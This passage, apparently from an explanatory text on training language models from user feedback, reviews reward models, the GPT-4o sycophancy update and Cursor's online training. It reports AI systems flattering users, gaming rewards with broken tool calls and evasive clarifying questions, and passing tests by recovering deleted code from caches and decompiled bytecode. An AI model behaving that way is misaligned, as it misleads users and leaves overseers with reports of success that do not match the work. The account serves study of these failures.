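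One practical advantage of ratings is that a researcher can correct for strict and generous raters. If one person gives three translations 3, 4 and 5 stars and another gives them 1, 2 and 3, their scores differ but have the same order and spacing. Subtracting each rater's average and dividing by that rater's standard deviation makes their scores identical. This correction raised alpha for the ratings from 0.23 to 0.28. Keeping only the eight most self-consistent raters raised it further, to 0.51, while a similar selection for comparisons left five people and an alpha of 0.39. A website can't easily do either, since a shopper who rates a single title has no average to subtract.

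### From 800 judgements to unlimited scores

Eight hundred ratings are very few for a neural translation system, which normally trains on millions of sentences. A reward model makes fuller use of them. It is a second network that takes a source sentence and a translation and predicts the rating people would give. Training minimises the squared difference between predicted and actual ratings. The model can then score any translation of any sentence as often as needed, which again allows methods that need several scores for the same input. To learn from comparisons instead of ratings, Kreutzer and colleagues fitted the reward model with the Bradley–Terry formula.

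They tested the reward models on a system that had never trained on TED talks:

| Source of reward | BLEU on TED talks |
|---|---|
| None (starting system) | 27.0 |
| 800 human ratings, used directly as a log | 27.5 |
| Reward model trained on human comparisons | 27.8 |
| Reward model trained on human ratings | 28.1 |
| Reward model trained on simulated ratings of the same translations | 28.2 |
| Simulated score for every new translation | 32.5 |

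Training with the reward model learned from human ratings gained 1.1 points, about twice as much as training on the ratings directly. Fine-tuning on reference translations of the talks could have added up to 7. The last three rows help to explain the difference. Replacing the human ratings with noise-free simulated ones improved the result by only 0.1 points, so human disagreement did little harm once the ratings were normalised and averaged. The larger loss came from using a reward model instead of a true score for each new translation. On unseen translations, the model's predictions correlated only weakly with the number of edits needed to match the reference (−0.22 when trained on human ratings, −0.26 when trained on simulated ones).

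Some of the 1.1 points may not have come from the human judgements, because the researchers also trained the reward model on 90,000 translations of other kinds of text, scored against references, to stop it from memorising 800 examples. They kept exploration low, with a sampling temperature of 0.5, because the reward model could be badly wrong about translations unlike those in its training data.

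### How training exploits a reward model's mistakes

That precaution guards against a general problem called reward hacking, or gaming the reward, in which training exploits a reward model's errors. Suppose a reward model is right about nearly every answer but gives a score of 1 to any answer containing a certain odd phrase, when such answers are really worth 0.2. If 1 percent of the original model's answers contain the phrase, the average error is 0.008, so the reward model looks accurate when tested on ordinary answers. But answers with the phrase earn the highest reward, so training makes them more common. Once nearly all answers contain it, the average error is nearly 0.8. A reward model's accuracy before training is therefore weak evidence of its accuracy afterwards.

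In *Reinforcement Learning from User Feedback*, Han, Chen and colleagues (2025) trained a reward model on a million replies from Meta's chatbot to predict which ones users would mark with a heart. Users do this for about one message in a thousand. Across ten versions of the chatbot, the reward model's average score on a fixed set of prompts correlated at 0.95 with the rate of hearts from live users. However, none of those versions had been trained directly on hearts, so the test included no answers optimized to earn them.

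They then trained a 70-billion-parameter Llama model on separate rewards for helpfulness, safety and predicted hearts. The weights for helpfulness and safety stayed at 0.7 and 0.3, and the weight for hearts was 0, 0.1 or 0.3. In live tests with at least a million prompts for each version, the rate of hearts rose by 9.7 percent at a weight of 0.1 and by 28 percent at 0.3. Safety scores fell in both versions, and helpfulness scores fell more as the weight for hearts increased.

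The most visible change was a bubblier tone. When hearts had too much influence, the model also began to end its replies with "Bye! Sending Love!" Users often leave a heart at the end of a friendly conversation, so the habit probably came from farewells and hearts occurring together in the data. The reward model also gave low scores to some proper refusals, because users rarely send a heart after being refused. Filtering the training data barely reduced this bias, so Han and colleagues relied on the safety reward to counteract it.

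### The GPT-4o update that users liked

In April 2025 OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o, then the model behind ChatGPT, and began withdrawing it within days. The updated model flattered users, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) explains that the update added a reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. OpenAI believed that this and other changes, which had each looked beneficial separately, together weakened the main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy.

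A small calculation shows how that can happen. Suppose a user asks about a risky business plan. A candid answer benefits the user by 0.8 and gets an average rating of 0.6, while a flattering answer has a benefit of 0.3 and a rating of 0.9. If the training reward gives weight w to ratings and 1 − w to a good measure of benefit, the flattering answer's lead is

$$0.3\,w - 0.5\,(1 - w) = 0.8\,w - 0.5$$

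which is negative until w reaches 0.625. Below that point, training favours candour and the ratings seem harmless. Above it, training favours flattery. Several new signals that all lean towards agreeable answers could cross the threshold together even if none would do so alone.

The update generally did well on OpenAI's automatic tests, but none of the tests used to decide on a release measured sycophancy. Users in a small trial seemed to like the new model. Some expert testers said its behaviour felt slightly off, but OpenAI released it anyway because of the positive signals from users. The trial was a poor safeguard against sycophancy because it relied partly on the same thumbs-up and thumbs-down feedback that had gone into the reward, and a test has to measure something else to catch a bias in the reward.

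OpenAI presented its explanation as an early assessment and did not report an experiment that removed only the thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. The case is good evidence that users can approve of a model that serves them worse, but it does not show how much of the flattery came from their ratings. In *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, a shorter account published first, OpenAI blamed too much attention to short-term feedback and promised to give more weight to long-term satisfaction. As in the support chat, a rating of one reply misses what happens afterwards. Giving more weight to long-term satisfaction would help when the user later discovers an error, but not when the user never learns that the advice was bad.

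### Code completion as a contextual bandit

How people use an output can be more informative than their opinion of it. The Tab feature in Cursor's code editor predicts a programmer's next edit after each keystroke or cursor movement. The programmer presses the Tab key to accept the suggestion or keeps typing to ignore it. Tab handles over 400 million requests a day, so the company gets many of these decisions without asking anyone for a rating.

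Jackson, Kravtsov and Jain, in *Improving Cursor Tab with online RL*, explain how they train on them. The state of the code is the context, and the action is either a suggestion or no suggestion. In a simplified version of their reward, an accepted suggestion earns 0.75, a rejected one −0.25, and showing nothing earns 0. If the programmer accepts with probability p, the expected reward for showing the suggestion is

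$$0.75\,p - 0.25\,(1 - p) = p - 0.25$$

so a policy that maximises reward makes a suggestion only when p is above 25 percent. The policy never has to output an estimate of p. An alternative would be to leave the generator alone and train a separate filter to hide weak suggestions, as GitHub Copilot, a rival product, apparently did in 2022. Cursor preferred to train the generator itself with a policy gradient, so that it would stop producing them.

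This is about as close to a true contextual bandit as a commercial text generator gets. Each suggestion receives one reward, soon after it appears, and the programmer never sees the alternatives. The match isn't perfect, because an accepted suggestion changes the code and therefore the next context. The company's actual reward also depends on the suggestion's size and on the chance to jump elsewhere in the code and suggest more.

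To keep the samples on-policy, Cursor releases a new version, collects users' decisions about its suggestions, and trains on those decisions. Each round of release and collection takes one and a half to two hours. The model that Cursor announced in September 2025 made 21 percent fewer suggestions than its predecessor, and users accepted them at a 28 percent higher rate. Multiplying 0.79 by 1.28 gives 1.01, so users accepted about as many suggestions as before and ignored far fewer. If they had previously accepted 30 percent of suggestions, rejections would have fallen by about 30 percent.

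Acceptance is still only a stand-in for usefulness. With the simplified reward, a closing bracket that programmers accept 95 percent of the time scores 0.70 on average, while a ten-line function that they accept 40 percent of the time scores 0.15, although the function saves far more work. According to GitHub's *The road to better completions*, the company first aimed for the highest possible acceptance rate for Copilot, then realised that this could favour many short, simple suggestions. It added other goals, including the number of characters that users accept and keep.

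### Retraining an agent on its users

Composer, Cursor's coding agent, reads files, runs commands and edits programs over many steps, so its training is much further from a bandit problem. Cursor already trained Composer in simulated coding environments. Jackson and colleagues argue that it is easy to simulate a computer but not the person directing the agent, and that feedback from live use avoids the errors of a simulated user.

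In each five-hour cycle, the company collects billions of tokens from interactions with the current version, trains on them and runs a set of tests before release. The short cycle keeps the data nearly on-policy, but the signal is noisy enough to require very large batches. In live comparisons using Composer 1.5, the share of edits that stayed in the user's code rose by 2.28 percent, dissatisfied follow-up messages fell by 3.13 percent and response times fell by 10.3 percent.

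Composer learned two ways to game the reward, one of which was to make broken tool calls. At first, the company discarded any example in which Composer had called a tool incorrectly, and Composer began to make broken calls on tasks it would probably have failed. A discarded example produces no update of its own, but broken calls can still become more common. When Composer attempts a task and fails, training makes similar attempts less likely. Because the probabilities add up to 1, broken calls gain some of the probability those attempts lose. The company fixed this by counting broken calls as failures.

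The second problem was that Composer learned to ask clarifying questions instead of making risky changes. Part of its reward depended on the edits it made, and a question involves no edit, so the model could not be penalized for bad code when it asked one. Cursor's reward had no penalty for each turn, as the support chat's did, to reverse this incentive. The company noticed that the rate of edits was falling steeply and changed the reward.

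Jackson and colleagues suggest that gaming is more likely to be caught in live use than on a benchmark, because users who want to get work done will complain, and each complaint works like a bug report. This is plausible for faults that users notice and dislike, such as a failed tool call. It is less plausible for faults that users like, such as GPT-4o's flattery, which many seem to have enjoyed.

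### Tests can be gamed too

Unlike a user's rating, a unit test's result doesn't depend on mood or politeness, and it is normally the same every time. But the test measures only what it checks. Cursor's *Introducing Composer 2.5* describes training tasks in which an agent removes a feature from a working program and the model being trained has to reimplement it. The reward depends on whether the program's original tests pass.

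As the model improved, it found ways to pass the tests without doing the intended work. In one task, it found a leftover cache from a tool that checks Python code, worked out the file's format and recovered the definition of a deleted function. In another, it decompiled Java bytecode, the compiled form of a program, to reconstruct an interface it needed. The tests were correct in both cases, but the environment was flawed because it still contained parts of the answer. The company found this flaw by using monitoring tools to inspect the agent's actions.

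### When a reply stands in for the result

Kongsilp studied simulated customers who thanked a model for work they could not check, and also shoppers who could see whether they had received the right product. In the shopping study, a model with 0.6 billion parameters practised buying items in a simulated shop and trained each night on attempts that a judge had accepted. When the true result determined which attempts were accepted, the model's test score rose from 13 to about 62 out of 100 within a week and stayed there.

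A separate model that judged success from the shoppers' reactions was less reliable. In three of five runs, it misclassified a polite goodbye like "thank you so much for trying" as approval on the first night. After training on those failures, the shopping model almost stopped buying anything, and its score fell to between 0 and 3. An improved judge first checked whether the reaction was a clear verdict on the result, and ignored it if not. This cut the share of polite complaints and goodbyes classified as success from 15.8 to 1.0 percent, but the judge also missed more real approval.

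With the stricter judge, four of five runs scored between 53 and 60 after two weeks but dropped to between 9 and 22 by day 60. At most a tenth of the accepted attempts were failures, so bad examples don't obviously explain the decline. The model was learning from about two attempts a day, compared with about 20 when the judge knew the true result, and Kongsilp leaves open whether that was the cause. The model mostly learned to complete a purchase, which may make sudden collapses more likely than in a subtler task.

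### One piece of feedback per task

An office worker who asks an agent for a report will comment on it once and move on. *Agent Learning from Single-Feedback Deployment Experience* (Tan, Li and colleagues, 2026) introduces a set of tasks with the same restriction. The agent attempts each task once, and a simulated user returns a score between 0 and 1 and a written comment. Training on that single attempt teaches the agent little about what else might have worked.

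They address this by letting the agent practise after the task. The system saves a copy of the folder before the task begins, and the agent makes seven more attempts in copies of it. The original, untrained version of the model turns the user's feedback into a list of criteria and scores the new attempts against it, and a GRPO-style update compares these attempts with one another. The comparison excludes the user's score for the real attempt because the model scores more generously than the user, which would make the real attempt look worse than it was.

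Extra attempts help only if the scores are accurate enough to identify the better ones. Tan and colleagues prove that if each score is wrong by at most ε, apart from any error common to the whole group, choosing the attempt with the highest score loses at most 2ε in quality compared with choosing the best attempt. If true quality is equally likely to be anything between 0 and 1, one attempt averages 0.5 and the best of seven averages 0.875, so the extra attempts are worthwhile as long as ε is below about 0.19.

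On new tasks from AI research, a small Gemma model scored 21.3 before training, 37.0 after training on single attempts and 41.2 after training with extra attempts. The corresponding scores on office tasks were 40.2, 44.5 and 46.8. The method also did better than a version without the feedback when the user gave only a score, left half the tasks without feedback, or gave misleading feedback most of the time. The last result suggests that the feedback is only part of the benefit, because the list of criteria also draws on the agent's real attempt, which remains informative when the comment is wrong. Extra attempts are easier to set up for tasks that use a folder of files, which can be copied, than for a conversation already under way with a customer.

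### Error markings and written comments

Error markings, as when a user underlines "horse" in "The horse is small", come between a score and a gold output. One way to train on them is to maximise

$$\sum_{t=1}^{T} m_t \log p_\theta(y_t \mid x, y_{<t})$$

with m equal to 1 for unmarked words and 0 or a negative number for marked ones. Marking each word of a 20-word translation as right or wrong provides at most 20 bits, compared with 2.3 for a star rating and about 312 for a gold output. The learner avoids much of the credit assignment problem but still has to discover "house" for itself. Markings also demand more of the user. The shopper in Madrid could underline a word that makes no sense, but not a mistranslation that reads well.

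Written comments range from weak to strong feedback. "Bad translation" is a score in words, "It's a building, not an animal" locates the error and suggests a correction, and "it should say house" gives part of a gold output.

Kleine Buening, Hübotter and colleagues (2026), in *Aligning Language Models from User Interactions*, turn a user's next message into something like automatic error marking. Let x be the conversation so far, y the model's answer and o the user's reply. The method gives the same model the reply as an extra hint, and checks how that would have changed the probability of each token it wrote:

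$$A_t = \log \frac{p_\theta(y_t \mid x, o, y_{<t})}{p_\theta(y_t \mid x, y_{<t})}$$

In one example, a user asks for a yes or no answer on whether water is wet, the model answers "YES, water is wet", and the user objects that the answer should have been one word. Suppose the hint raises the probability of "YES" from 0.9 to 0.95 and lowers that of the comma from 0.6 to 0.05. The first token gets a credit of 0.05 and the second gets −2.5, so training mainly teaches the model to stop after "YES". The method uses no reward model. If the user changes the subject instead, the hint makes little difference and the credits are close to zero.

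The researchers trained several models on 14,000 logged conversations between real users and older chat models:

| Model and training | AlpacaEval 2 | IFEval | ArenaHard, hard prompts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B, before | 49.3 | 83.9 | 14.0 |
| Replies, conversations selected for feedback | 51.9 | 85.0 | 15.5 |
| Replies, random conversations | 50.7 | 84.5 | 13.4 |
| Qwen3-4B, before | 37.9 | 81.9 | 9.0 |
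| Replies, conversations selected for feedback | 46.1 | 83.2 | 7.8 |
| Imitating the logged answers | 18.9 | 73.2 | 3.1 |

IFEval tests whether a model follows explicit instructions, and the hard prompts are mostly mathematics and coding. The gains are modest except for the 4B model's on AlpacaEval, and that model got slightly worse at the hard prompts. In the eBay experiment, nearly all of the gain came from copying a better system's outputs. The last row shows that copying did serious damage here, so it can't explain the improvement. The method depends on the model's ability to understand a complaint, and Kleine Buening and colleagues warn that it cannot distinguish a helpful correction from a user's attempt to steer the model towards unsafe behaviour.

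A developer can write the hint instead of the user. An agent that calls a nonexistent tool gets an error message and may still finish the task, so one mistake among hundreds of calls hardly affects the final reward. For Composer 2.5, Cursor inserted a short reminder of the available tools at the point of the mistake. It then trained the model's probabilities without the reminder towards those it had with the reminder. This update applied only to that turn, and the ordinary reward still covered the whole task. *Online Experiential Learning for Language Models* uses no reward. In two text games, a model wrote general lessons from the games' messages and was then trained to play without the lessons as it would have played with them. The lessons worked much better as hints than the raw records of play.

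Using a comment to assign credit to each token doesn't always work best. Tan and colleagues compared their method, which turns the comment into criteria and scores whole attempts, with one that uses the comment to adjust individual tokens. Both methods received the same feedback and the same seven extra attempts at each research task, and scoring whole attempts gave better results. Their tasks involved long sequences of actions with files and tools, whereas the conversations that Kleine Buening and colleagues used contained shorter answers and more direct complaints.

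*Learning on the Job* (Tablan, Taylor and Bernhem, 2026) compares a bare score with a full correction. An agent handled 97 simulated banking requests, four times each. Its parameters never changed, but after each attempt it could write a lesson to an external memory and look it up later. One version of the agent was told only whether it had succeeded, while the other also received the verified sequence of actions after each failure. With the open-weight model Mistral Large, the version with one-bit feedback had an average success rate over the four rounds 1.6 times that of an agent without memory, and the version with corrections had a rate 2.6 times as high as the agent without memory. Corrections also led to at least one success on 22 of the 84 requests that the agent without memory never solved.

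After a failure, the agent with one-bit feedback could record only what to avoid, while the corrected agent could record what to do. But the four rounds repeated the same requests, so the corrected agent may already have had the answer in its notes when it saw a request again. The comparison therefore does not measure how well either kind of lesson applies to new requests. The researchers also work for the company that makes the memory system.
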